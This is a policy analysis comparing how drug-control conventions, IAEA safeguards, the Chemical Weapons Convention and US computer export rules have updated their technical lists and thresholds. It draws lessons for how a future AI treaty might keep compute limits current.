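Nitazenes are synthetic opioids, some much stronger than fentanyl. One of them, isotonitazepyne, is about ten times as potent as fentanyl at the main opioid receptor, according to the FDA, and has turned up in counterfeit medicines. The table gives the dates of each step from its detection to its control. They come from UNODC, the European Commission and two earlier UNODC notices, *Three new psychoactive substances and coca leaf under critical review* (2025) and *World Health Organization recommends three NPS for scheduling* (2026).

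| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2023 | First report of the drug |
| 18 August 2025 | UNODC announces the coming expert review |
| 20–22 October 2025 | The expert committee meets |
| 27 November 2025 | WHO recommends control |
| 9–13 March 2026 | The Commission adds the drug to Schedule I of the 1961 convention |
| 29 May 2026 | The Secretary-General notifies states, and the controls take effect |

The procedure took 219 days from the end of the expert meeting. At least 78 of those days passed between the vote and the Secretary-General's notice, a clerical step for which the convention sets no deadline. A treaty that required notice within a week would shorten such a procedure by almost a third.

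Two to three years had passed before the experts met. The committee reviewed two other new drugs at the same meeting, and both had gone unreviewed for longer. N-desethyl etonitazene, another nitazene, was first reported in 2021 and came under control on the same day as isotonitazepyne. MDMB-FUBINACA, a synthetic cannabinoid, first appeared in 2015. The Commission listed it under the 1971 convention, which adds a 180-day delay before controls take effect, so they will bind states only from 25 November 2026. The procedure for MDMB-FUBINACA will have taken 13 months, after about ten years without a review.

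MDMB-FUBINACA was rare until recently, so it would be unfair to blame slow experts for all ten years. UNODC recorded 5 detections in 2023 and 18 in 2024, and the committee linked the increase to a simpler way of making the drug. Under the 1971 convention, WHO must find sufficient evidence that people are abusing a substance, or are likely to, on a scale that creates a public health and social problem. That would have been hard to show for most of the decade.

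Laboratory evidence on the nitazenes was thin even when the committee reviewed them. Nobody had published a controlled study, in animals or in people, of whether one of them, isotonitazepyne, causes dependence. The committee inferred that it would, because it acts on the same receptor as morphine and closely resembles a nitazene that was already controlled. Chemists could have drawn much of that inference as soon as they knew the structure. Most of the evidence that accumulated between then and the review was of use, including overdoses and deaths.

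An AI body that feared a single model might cause a catastrophe would have to act on laboratory evidence, such as test results and the model's resemblance to others known to be dangerous, rather than wait for the equivalent of overdose reports. A provision in the 1961 convention might help. While the Commission waits for WHO's findings on a new substance, it may order all parties to apply the strictest general controls provisionally. A similar power would let an AI treaty's members halt a suspicious type of training for a few months while experts examined it.

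Even the ordinary route compares fairly well with the ozone procedure. If experts meet once a year and settle their agenda two months ahead, a need that arises at a random time waits eight months on average for a meeting. Another seven months of procedure brings the total to 15 months under the 1961 rules, compared with 21 months under the 1971 rules. If the computation needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of 3 a year, it would fall about fourfold in 15 months, sixfold in the ozone parties' 20 months and sevenfold in 21 months.

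### One substance at a time

The larger difficulty is the number of drugs. UNODC's early warning system had recorded a cumulative total of 1,444 new psychoactive substances by March 2026, according to UNODC's *Three NPS placed under international control at the 69th Session* (2026). If the system had found them all since it began in 2013, the average would be about 110 a year. The Commission added three to the controlled lists in 2026. The year before, according to UNODC, WHO had recommended five new substances and one medicine for control. A WHO official told the expert committee's 2025 meeting that it had reviewed only about 450 substances since 1949, according to CND Blog's *The forty-eighth Expert Committee on Drug Dependence (ECDD)* (2025).

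The comparison exaggerates the backlog, since many new drugs appear a few times and vanish. UNODC tries to direct the experts to the most harmful, prevalent and persistent ones. But drugs vanish partly because makers replace them. A chemist who changes one part of a listed molecule may get an equally strong drug that is not on any schedule.

Several countries have therefore stopped listing such drugs one at a time. The United States placed fentanyl-related substances under temporary control as a class in 2018 and made this permanent in 2025. China began controlling them as a class in 2019. A class rule describes a core chemical structure and the changes that chemists might make to it, so it covers variants before anyone has sold them. The chemical weapons schedules now list families of nerve agents in a similar way.

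Class rules have limits too, as the agenda for the expert committee's next meeting, on 19 to 22 October 2026, shows. UNODC's *Five new psychoactive substances and two medicines under review* (2026) lists etomethazene among the nitazenes, but it has a methyl group where a typical nitazene has a nitro group, so a class defined by the nitro group would miss it. Two other opioids on the agenda, cychlorphine and spirochlorphine, belong to a separate family, the orphines, which even a broad definition of nitazenes would not cover. Governments can define a class more broadly, but it will then include molecules that nobody has tested. Some may be harmless or medically useful, and researchers may need a licence to find out.

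Listing AI models one by one would be even less practical. Making a new drug takes a chemist and some equipment, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it into a technically different model in days. A treaty that banned a particular model would also have to ban everything derived from it, including smaller models trained on its outputs. Techniques would be harder to group. If the parties banned one way of making models reason for longer, developers would look for another with the same result, much as the drug makers found the orphines.

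Britain went further in 2016 and banned the supply of all psychoactive substances except familiar ones such as alcohol, caffeine and medicines. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues takes the same approach with its list of approved training methods. A new method is unlawful until the technical body approves it, so delay leaves no gap in the controls, but it does hold up developers, including those with harmless ideas. A body that took 15 months over each approval would face constant pressure to relax the rule or hurry its checks.

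### When experts and governments disagree

Ketamine is the best-known example of medical advice holding back a listing. China asked for international control because of widespread recreational use. WHO's experts advised against it, since ketamine is an essential anaesthetic in places that lack the equipment and staff for alternatives, and strict controls could have kept it out of rural hospitals. China, which had first asked for the strictest schedule of the 1971 convention, then asked for the mildest instead. In March 2015 the Commission postponed the decision and left the drug off the lists.

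It is less clear whether the Commission could lawfully have overruled the experts. Under the 1971 text, if WHO finds that a drug meets the criteria, governments may then weigh other factors. The text doesn't expressly cover what they may do if WHO finds that a drug doesn't meet them. An AI treaty should settle this in advance. If experts reported that a model could not help a novice make a pathogen, some governments would still want to restrict it, perhaps because a rival had built it.

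In January 2019, WHO's experts recommended several changes to loosen controls on cannabis, which was then in both Schedule I and Schedule IV of the 1961 convention. Schedule IV is for drugs that are particularly harmful and have no substantial medical advantages to offset the harm. WHO's *Health products policy and standards* attributes the recommendations to the emerging therapeutic role of cannabis-based medicines. Governments did not vote until December 2020, when they removed cannabis from Schedule IV by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention. They adopted none of WHO's other recommendations. Cannabis remained in Schedule I, so the parties still had to restrict it to medical and scientific use.

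If one supporter had voted the other way, the proposal would have failed on a tie. Under the 1971 convention's voting rules, it would have fallen nine votes short. Some of the 25 opposing governments may have feared that voters would see the change as an endorsement of cannabis, and diplomats are there to consider such consequences. But Schedule IV depends largely on a medical judgement, and because the 1961 convention does not make WHO's view of the medicine decisive, a government could reject the finding without showing that the science was wrong.

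Domestic law can give medical advice more weight. The US health department's recommendation binds the American delegate when the Commission considers a drug under the 1971 convention, according to the FDA, but not when it considers one under the 1961 convention. The department must also invite public comments on proposals under the 1971 convention, though in 2026 it allowed only six days, from 27 February to 5 March. An AI treaty could require every government to publish its own technical assessment before it votes, and preferably to allow more than six days for comments.

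The Commission can act even when its members are divided. IDPC's *Progress amidst uncertainty* (2026), a report by a network of campaigning organisations, describes the March 2026 session as more divisive than before and says that the "Vienna consensus", the Commission's habit of avoiding votes on its resolutions, has ended. The members still accepted all three of WHO's proposals for new controls. These were easy cases, since none of the drugs had a recognised medical use, but an unrelated dispute could have blocked them at an NPT review conference.

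The division of labour worked least well for coca leaf. WHO's experts decided in the 1950s that chewing coca leaf was a form of addiction, and the negotiators put the leaf in Schedule I in 1961. Bolivia, where many people chew it, left the convention in 2012 and rejoined in 2013 with a reservation that protects the practice. In 2023 Bolivia asked WHO for a new review.

The expert committee found little harm in coca leaf itself. It knew of no fatal overdose from traditional use, and in a study of more than 1,300 people who chewed the leaf, 2.3% met the criterion for dependence. The committee still recommended keeping the leaf in Schedule I. People can extract cocaine from it easily and profitably, so the committee judged that it met the convention's test of convertibility into a controlled drug. The committee also feared that weaker controls would be dangerous while cocaine production was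 growing. Production rose by 34% in 2023 alone. Since the recommendation involved no change, the Commission did not have to vote (WHO, 2026).

*Coca review denouement*, from the Transnational Institute, a research and advocacy group, calls the conclusion disputable and blames defects in both the treaty and WHO's procedure. According to Busby's *Coca Prohibition Is More Harmful Than The Plant Itself*, a review that WHO commissioned for the committee had found "substantial public health harms" from efforts to control coca. The 1961 criteria cover what a drug does and what people can make from it, not what happens when governments suppress it, so even strong evidence of such harm had no obvious place in the decision.

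The convertibility test also goes beyond medicine. Under WHO's guidance, the experts had to forecast whether conversion would be "practicable and profitable" for an illegal manufacturer. Because they recommended no change, governments that disagreed had nothing to vote on. Finke's proposal, which would let the parties relax an AI limit only with the approval of an expert council, carries the same risk. Experts asked whether a new safety method works might refuse approval because they distrust the companies that would use it. The parties could guard against this by letting a fixed share of them, say a third, force a vote on any finding that leaves the rules unchanged.

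## How are technical terms changed in nuclear safeguards and the Chemical Weapons Convention?

Nuclear safeguards and the Chemical Weapons Convention, the closest precedents for an AI treaty in international security, have short procedures for technical changes, but governments have hardly used them. By contrast, governments vote on whether to control new drugs almost every year, because WHO keeps sending them recommendations.

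### Adding a material to the nuclear definition

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear programmes to detect whether a state is diverting material to weapons. Its inspections depend on definitions in Article XX of its founding treaty, the Statute. The article defines "special fissionable material" as plutonium-239, uranium-233, enriched uranium and "such other fissionable material as the Board of Governors" decides to add, according to the English text printed in East Germany's law gazette (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1974). The Board has 35 member states. It takes most decisions by a majority of those present and voting (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1974), so 18 governments could add a material even if all 35 voted.

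*Reconciling IAEA Safeguards Requirements in a Treaty* (1999) explains that the agency applies safeguards to "nuclear material" as Article XX defines it. The Board can add materials to that definition, but the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the template for agreements with the NPT's non-nuclear parties, greatly limits the effect of this power. Under paragraph 112, a material that the Board adds later comes under an existing agreement only when the state concerned accepts it.

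About 180 states have such agreements. States with no interest in the new material could accept the addition without giving anything up, while the few producing it would have the most reason to delay. Under the same clause in an AI treaty, the council might add models trained on biological data, but the country with the strongest such model could stay outside the rule indefinitely.

In the 1990s, the Board faced the question of whether to add neptunium and americium to the definition. Reactors produce both, and some countries were studying how to separate them from nuclear waste. WISE International's *Nuclear weapons from nuclear waste* reports a warning from the analyst David Albright that a state without nuclear weapons could build up enough of either for a bomb without any international inspection. He expected that changing the definition would take time.

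In 1999 the Board chose a voluntary scheme instead. According to the IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms, the Board judged that neptunium posed a considerably lower risk than uranium or plutonium, and that americium posed practically none at the time. The agency wrote to 39 states, asking them to report their stocks, exports and separation of the two materials and to commit to annual updates. It also began to check how some plants processed their material, so that it could warn the Board if the quantities became large enough to matter.

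The acceptance clause probably made it easier to choose letters over a formal addition. For a formal addition, the agency would have had to seek the consent of each state with an existing agreement. It also sought consent through the letters, but without a dispute over whether neptunium belonged in the same category as plutonium. But a government that ignored its letter broke no obligation. An AI agency could use similar letters to learn about a new training method before anyone knew whether it was dangerous, though they would be a weak basis for stopping a developer that had already decided to use the method.

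### Equipment lists that have not changed since 1997

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run an extensive secret weapons programme. Routine inspections had concentrated on the material that states declared, so they could miss a programme that used none of it. The Board responded by approving the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. States that adopt a protocol based on this model give inspectors more information and wider access.

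The Model Additional Protocol has two technical annexes. The first lists 15 activities, such as making rotor tubes for uranium centrifuges, and a state must report the scale of each one every year. The second lists equipment and materials whose export a state must report every quarter. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares the reports with one another and with trade data, so an undeclared export can point to a secret plant.

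Here the negotiators did delegate a binding power to the Board. Under Article 16.b, it may amend either annex on the advice of a working group of experts, and the amendment takes effect four months later without ratification by any parliament. Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues (2023), in *Panel Discussion*, explain that the change would apply to every state's protocol at once, so that reporting duties don't diverge. Four months would be fast for a compute threshold. If the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 3 a year, it would fall by less than a third in that time.

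Goodman and Stern (2023), in *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*, show from the negotiating record that delegating the updates was a compromise. Most governments agreed in 1996 that the lists would need updating, but some wanted changes to be approved by each state or by the General Conference, in which all the agency's members sit. Others feared that this would be too cumbersome. Belgium proposed the expert group, which any member state may join. The negotiators rejected a suggestion that the agency's staff choose the experts, so each interested government sends its own. The group would normally decide by consensus, as the Board usually does.

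Negotiators also used the promise of easy amendment to settle disputes. They disagreed over whether the first annex should cover the recovery of tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the yield of some nuclear weapons. The chair proposed adopting the items everyone accepted and leaving the others for later, and tritium is still not on the list.

The Board has never used its power under Article 16.b. As of May 2023, twenty-six years after it approved the model, no government had made a formal proposal, and both annexes were unchanged. The equipment list came from the Trigger List of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries that coordinate their controls. The group has kept revising its own list. Sevini and colleagues report that it added four kinds of equipment in 1997, one in 2000, another in 2007 and four more in 2013. The 1997 additions left the annex out of date almost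 from the start.

*The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (Mayhew 2023) describes a study of 38 technologies that the annexes do not cover, with case studies of 12. The technologies include electrorefiners, which are used in some newer methods of reprocessing spent fuel. Some existing entries are also out of date. For example, one identifies reactor coolant pumps by an American engineering standard that has since been revised, so an exporter may not report a pump certified under the newer version. An expert group might also remove items such as nuclear-grade graphite, which has become so much easier to obtain that reports on it may no longer help inspectors.

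These gaps weaken the safeguards system but do not disable it. Goodman and Stern note that the main safeguards agreements define duties by function, so they apply to any variant of the nuclear fuel cycle. The lists help the agency find things it might otherwise miss. If the equivalent list in an AI treaty contained the ceiling on training runs, the treaty would fail if the list went 26 years without an update.

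### Why nobody has made a proposal

A majority of the Board could presumably have updated the equipment list within a few months. The Board came closest to doing so between 2005 and 2007, when its Committee 25 was considering how to strengthen safeguards. In 2006 the agency's staff suggested that the committee recommend an expert group to review both annexes, but the committee could not agree on any recommendations. Mayhew attributes this to the committee's being political from the outset, and Sevini and colleagues call it the template for how not to run a technical review.

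Since then, nobody has been required to propose an update. According to Sevini and colleagues, member states and the agency's staff would each prefer the other to propose one. Some governments may also fear having to change their domestic laws, even though the protocol requires no new ratification. An update every two years would have been routine, but a first update after 25 years would mean debating many items at once and would look like a political initiative. Mayhew therefore recommends that the Board review the annexes regularly, whether or not it expects to change them.

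All three papers favour an update, but they are not fully independent, because Mayhew also took part in the panel that Sevini and colleagues summarise. A sceptical government might argue that the lists work well enough and that extra reporting would burden its industry, but none has needed to, because there has been no proposal to oppose.

The negotiators might have avoided the problem by tying the annex to the suppliers' list, so that each revision carried over automatically. The agency's staff had suggested a similar link for an earlier voluntary reporting scheme, which would have used the suppliers' list "as amended from time to time". In 1993 the Board accepted the list "for reasons of convenience only" and insisted on approving any changes itself. It approved two changes, in 1994 and 1996, and has considered none since 1997.

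Many IAEA members do not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and would have been letting it set their obligations. China would have the same objection to an AI treaty that defined covered chips by reference to American export controls. The list would stay current, but officials in Washington could change it to suit American policy.

Sevini and colleagues propose starting with informal technical talks between the agency's staff and a small group of countries that have the technology. More countries would then join, and the Board would set up the formal expert group only once support was clear. That might break the deadlock over the annexes. It would be a strange way to run a compute ceiling, because the treaty's fast procedure would begin only after governments had finished a slow, informal one.

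### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The agency can change another important number, the amount of nuclear material that counts as significant, even more easily. The standard agreement defines the aim of safeguards as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", as quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, but it does not specify those quantities. The agency sets them at 8 kg for plutonium and at 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20% of that isotope. It could change these figures without any state having to ratify the change.

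A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material with which someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive. It determines how closely inspectors must measure a plant's stocks and, with an estimate of how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon, how often they must visit. The International Atomic Energy Agency adopted its figures for significant quantities in the 1970s on the advice of its Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of outside experts. The figures come from estimates in a 1967 United Nations study.

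In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the figures were far too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium and exploded with the force of about 20,000 tonnes of TNT. They calculated that the same design with 3 kg would yield about 1,000 tonnes, and that a skilled designer could get the same yield from 1 kg. They wanted the agency to cut its figures about eightfold.

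Part of the disagreement arises because the agency's 8 kg figure for plutonium includes material that would be lost in converting and shaping it, so the weapon itself would contain less. If a core needed 6 kg, the figure would allow for a quarter of the material to be lost. This allowance is a reasonable answer to the comparison with the Nagasaki bomb, particularly for a country's first weapon, but it does not answer the claim that a much smaller core would work. Cochran and Paine also counted a device with a blast of 1,000 tonnes as a nuclear weapon, which is clearly justified by the harm it would do to people nearby.

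Cost was another reason to leave the figures alone, because lower ones would have required more frequent visits and finer measurements. The IAEA Bulletin (1999) describes budgets with almost no real growth since the late 1980s, while the number of safeguards agreements, plants and tonnes of material kept rising. The OTA, then the US Congress's office for studying technology, found that governments were giving the agency broader responsibilities than it could fund without cutting other safeguards work.

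At some plants, no affordable measurement would be precise enough. Suppose a reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its operators can account for the flow to within 1%. The uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities of 8 kg each. If the agency lowered the significant quantity to 1 kg, the same uncertainty would equal 80 significant quantities, with no change at the plant. The agency would have had to admit that it fell further short of its goal.

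The IAEA could also say that a lower figure would not have exposed Iraq's secret programme. The reforms of the 1990s were meant to find undeclared activities, through environmental sampling, wider access for inspectors and new reports under the protocol. That was probably a better use of a limited budget than looking for smaller losses at known plants. An AI inspectorate with a slightly outdated threshold might likewise do better to look for hidden data centres than to refine the threshold.

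The International Atomic Energy Agency still uses 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, about half a century after it adopted those figures. The physics of plutonium has not changed, so this is weaker evidence of neglect than it would be in AI, where the right number changes every year. But critics proposed an eightfold reduction, and the agency had expert advisers and the legal freedom to change the figures. It also had to meet any target it set, which gave it a reason to keep figures it could enforce. An inspectorate that chose the compute threshold under an AI treaty would face the same temptation, which is a reason to let a separate body choose it.

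### How the chemical schedules changed

The Chemical Weapons Convention keeps its lists of chemicals in an annex, and Article XV provides two ways to change the text. An ordinary amendment fails if a single party votes against it at a special conference, and every party that votes for it must then ratify it. Paragraph 4 allows a simpler route for technical and administrative changes to the annexes, and for all changes to the chemical lists. This route cannot be used to change the rules for challenge inspections, which one party can demand on another's territory. The nuclear test-ban treaty protects its inspection rules in a similar way.

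Paragraph 5 sets out the simpler route. A party sends a proposal to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who evaluates its consequences. The Executive Council, made up of 41 governments that the parties elect, then recommends that the parties accept or reject it. If no party objects to the recommendation, it stands. If a party objects, the full conference of the parties decides at its next session, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. The result binds every party, with no right to opt out.

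The parties had used this route for minor changes to the inspection rules, such as letting laboratories skip the usual notice when shipping tiny amounts of a shellfish toxin for medical tests. They had never altered the lists of chemicals until the attack in Salisbury, England, on 4 March 2018. Someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed. Both survived, but a woman later exposed to the poison died. The United Kingdom blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

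The convention's general definition already made the agent illegal as a weapon. Adding its family to Schedule 1, the strictest list, would require parties to declare any production, limit their stocks and open the production sites to inspection. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to the schedule. The table compares the treaty's deadlines with the progress of their proposal.

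| Step | Deadline in Article XV | Joint proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A party submits a proposal | None | 16 October 2018 |
| The Director-General evaluates it | 60 days after receipt | Due by 15 December 2018 |
| The Executive Council makes a recommendation | 90 days after receipt | 14 January 2019, in favour |
| Parties may object | 90 days after they receive the recommendation | Russia objected |
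| The conference decides, if there is an objection | Its next session | 27 November 2019, adopted |
| The change takes effect | 180 days after notice of approval | 7 June 2020 |

The Council made its recommendation on the joint proposal on the last permitted day, and Russia dissociated itself from the decision. Russia had meanwhile proposed its own list of five groups of chemicals, but other governments doubted that all of them belonged in Schedule 1. The Council did not recommend that list in February 2019. Russia then objected to the joint proposal, which sent it to the conference.

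Over the following months the two sides compromised. Russia dropped its most disputed group, and in November the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. Schedule 1 gained the two families in the joint proposal and, from Russia's proposal, one more Novichok and a separate class of nerve agents called carbamates. Both sides could therefore claim to have strengthened the treaty without agreeing on who had carried out the attack.

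The possibility of a vote probably helped the Novichok proposal. In June 2018 the parties had voted 82 to 24 to give the OPCW the power to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks, despite Russia's strong opposition. Russia knew that it could delay the Novichok proposal but might not be able to defeat it. Its objection moved the decision to a meeting where it could be outvoted, whereas an objection at an NPT review conference blocks a decision for five years.

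The objection still delayed the change by about eight months. The joint proposal took effect almost twenty months after its submission, but it could have done so in a year, around October 2019, if every party had accepted the Council's recommendation. The final 180-day wait would be hard to justify for a training ceiling that inspectors urgently needed to lower, although the Council or the conference may set a different period.

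Even so, the chemical parties updated their list in twenty months, while the nuclear Board has not begun to update its own in a quarter of a century. An attack had made the gap in the chemical list impossible to ignore, and no comparable event has drawn attention to unreported coolant pumps. The chemical procedure also helped once governments had started it. A single party could propose a change, and every later stage had a deadline or a fixed meeting at which someone had to respond. In the nuclear procedure, Article 16.b sets a date only for what happens after the Board has decided.

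### Scientists who cannot propose a change

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a standing body of 25 specialists, played only a small part in adding the Novichoks to the list. The Director-General appoints its members from candidates that governments nominate. They serve as individuals and advise the Director-General, who passes their findings on to the parties. For narrower subjects, the Director-General can set up temporary working groups that include outside experts.

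The advisory board was poorly placed to give early warning. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, published structures for Novichoks in 2008, but in 2013 the board reported that it had too little information to comment on their existence or properties. Its members had no right to see secret intelligence, and governments that knew more had reasons to keep quiet, because a published formula helps anyone who wants to make the poison. The Director-General asked the board for advice on new nerve agents only after the Salisbury attack.

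Capability criteria for AI would raise the same difficulty. A developer or government would often hold the most useful evidence about a dangerous model, and people might learn what to try from a detailed public test for pathogen design. An advisory body would need access to confidential results and permission to explain its conclusions without publishing all of the results.

The advisory board's work now includes AI, through a temporary working group that the Director-General set up in 2025. The group is examining how AI could help people design or make toxic chemicals, and how the OPCW could use it for verification. If AI speeds up the development of new poisons, the schedules will omit even more of the chemicals that the general definition covers, and the board may be the first body in the system to notice.

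The Chemical Weapons Convention's scientific advisers cannot start the process of updating its lists of chemicals, because Article XV allows only the parties to propose changes. In 2018 three governments proposed adding Novichok agents after an attack on the territory of an ally. Without an attack, a government might hesitate to reveal what it knew or to antagonise the country that had developed the chemical. An AI treaty could let its scientists submit proposals, which would start the same deadlines as a government's proposal and leave the decision to governments.

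## How have laws with computing thresholds kept them current?

No treaty yet limits computing power, but American export law has done so for more than thirty years, and officials have had to raise the limit repeatedly. The limit determines which computers a company may sell to countries such as China and Russia without a licence. The government controls these sales because fast computers can help with weapons design, encryption and military operations. The European Union and two American states have since put computing thresholds in their AI laws.

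### A thousandfold rise in eight years

In the 1990s the US Commerce Department measured computers' performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), using a formula that combined the speeds of a machine's processors into one figure. MTOPS measures a rate, whereas FLOP counts all the operations in a training run, so a limit set in MTOPS resembled a cap on the size of a computing cluster more than a cap on training.

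*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report, traces the successive US limits on computer exports. The table shows the performance level above which an exporter needed a licence. From 1996, the figures are for civilian buyers in a group of about fifty countries that included China, Russia and India.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS |
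|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold between the start of 1994, when it was still 195 MTOPS, and January 2002, or by a factor of about 2.4 a year. If it had stayed at the 1996 level, it would soon have covered home computers, since most new desktops in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. The president could raise the limit without new legislation, so changes could be quick, but they were irregular. He left it alone for three and a half years after January 1996, then he and his successor raised it five times in thirty months.

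These updates all loosened the controls, so companies that wanted to sell more computers had a reason to ask for them. The January 2002 increase began with a letter from a coalition of computer makers, according to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by GAO, which audits the government for Congress. A ceiling on AI training would usually have to be lowered, which would not help any company sell more. Developers might instead lobby for a delay.

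### What Congress asked for and what it got

Congress worried that the limits were rising too fast. A defence act passed in November 1997 required the president to justify each increase in a report covering whether other countries already sold such computers, what military uses they might have, and how those uses would affect national security.

The act also created a separate notification level. An exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to one of the listed countries, and any of four government departments could insist on a licence within ten days. The president could raise this level too, but the new figure took effect only six months after his report.

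The six-month wait was long for the computer industry. An increase to 6,500 MTOPS that President Clinton reported in July 1999 took effect on 1 February 2000, the day his administration announced the next increase, to 12,500. That increase took effect in mid-August, and Clinton reported another on 30 August. For the rest of the year, a sale to China above 12,500 MTOPS needed advance notice, but only a sale above 28,000 needed a licence. Congress later shortened the wait to 60 days, so the level Clinton reported on 19 January 2001 took effect on 20 March, according to *High Performance Computer Export*.

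The reports were weak. The one for the 2002 increase predicted that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, running at nearly 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available within weeks from ten named companies. GAO contacted all ten and found that by May 2002 only Unisys was making one. Commerce officials had not formally studied foreign availability, because the industry had made its case informally. The report also barely covered military uses and did not assess how useful the machines might be to China and Russia, which had already shown that they could use such computers.

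The Commerce Department replied that its review had been thorough. The State Department accepted several of the criticisms but argued that they didn't matter much, because countries could get around the limit by linking smaller computers into clusters. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) had itself called the system ineffective for this reason. Clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS by 1999, while the limit set in August 2000 was 28,000. But a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that a cluster was less capable than a single high-performance computer. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, also told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build.

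The duty to give reasons therefore delayed some updates without making them well reasoned. GAO could criticise a report but could not send it back, and Congress would have had to pass a law to stop an increase. Under an AI treaty, an independent body could write the technical assessment before governments chose a figure, so they could not use it merely to defend a decision they had already made.

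### Ten years to replace a metric

In 1995 a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments found MTOPS a poor basis for export controls. By 2001, GAO, the Defense Science Board and a Washington think tank had called for dropping it. That January, Clinton said he favoured ending the controls on these computers because there was no meaningful standard for them, but he kept the controls because the 1997 act required them. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing those requirements.

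MTOPS had no obvious replacement. Officials considered counting processors, but experts disagreed about what counted as one. A formula that included memory or the speed of connections would have required more of the manufacturers' confidential data. Some defenders of MTOPS admitted its faults but preferred an imperfect benchmark to none.

In 2006, the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, finally replaced MTOPS with weighted teraflops in its rule *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*. The new formula takes a computer's peak rate in trillions of calculations per second on 64-bit numbers, the long format used in scientific work. It multiplies this rate by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for other processors.

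The first limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops. A vector supercomputer reached it at about 0.83 trillion calculations per second, and a cluster of ordinary processors at 2.5 trillion. The weights let the government keep control of specialised machines, which it considered more important for national security, while lifting controls on systems that anyone could assemble.

Even then, the choice of number was hard to check. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that officials had not documented how they chose 0.75. Since the 2002 increase, the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for export under extensive conditions. Under the new threshold, 28 of these could go to countries such as China and Russia without a licence. The Defense Department answered that listing every military use of such machines was impractical because the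 technology changed so quickly. That may be true, but the law required such a list, and the administration had not asked Congress to change the law.

The change of metric also exposed a figure of 500 MTOPS in another section of the export regulations. Officials used this figure to decide how to handle certain licence applications, and the Bureau admitted that it had "repeatedly overlooked" it while raising the main limit. Drafters of an AI treaty could avoid this by stating each threshold once and referring to it wherever else it applies.

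The new formula later had a serious gap, because it left out calculations on short numbers, and developers train AI models mostly with short numbers. The old formula had counted these calculations, which cheap processors did for graphics and video, but officials dropped them because they exaggerated a machine's scientific power. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, can do about 16 times as many calculations per second on 16-bit numbers as on 64-bit ones, so the formula counted little of the performance that made the chip valuable for AI.

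The United States issued a rule on advanced chips on 7 October 2022. It set limits on a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handled, and on how fast the chip could exchange data with others. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version of the A100 with the same processing speed and a slower connection. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the limit on connection speed and added one on processing power relative to the chip's size.

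That replacement took one year, whereas replacing MTOPS took more than ten. In 2023 one government could act alone, and it could see exactly how a company had designed around its rule. The parties to an AI treaty would have the same reason to close such a gap, but the government whose developers had used it might object.

### Annual revision by consensus

The computer limit has also been set internationally, through the Wassenaar Arrangement. This group of 42 states, founded in 1996, coordinates export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its members include Russia but not China. National experts negotiate changes to the common control lists during the year, and the members adopt them by consensus at a plenary meeting, usually in December. The arrangement is voluntary, and each government puts the changes into its own law and decides which exports to license.

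The members have revised the lists every year, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). After the 2015 meeting, the bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) changed 58 entries in the American list and added two. It also removed controls on some seals and gaskets because tests had shown that they resisted heat and chemicals less well than governments had thought.

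This record is much better than that of the nuclear review conferences, which also need consensus. Meeting every year probably helps, because a failed proposal can return the next year and no single meeting has to settle everything. The lists the members agree on are also not legally binding, so each member has less to lose by letting a change through.

An annual review does not guarantee that anyone looks at every entry. The members left one entry, on several industrial metalworking processes, unchanged from 1996 until December 2021. By then manufacturers were using the processes to make cars and golf clubs.

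After agreement at Wassenaar, the United States also had to apply each decision itself. The table shows how long this took for five decisions on the computer limit. The dates come from the rules already mentioned, from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) and from its notice on the 2009 decision.

| Change | Wassenaar decision | In force in the United States | Delay |
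|---|---|---|---|
| 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS | December 2002 | December 2003 | 12 months |
| MTOPS replaced, limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops | December 2005 | April 2006 | 4 months |
| Increase in weighted teraflops | December 2009 | April 2011 at the earliest | At least 16 months |
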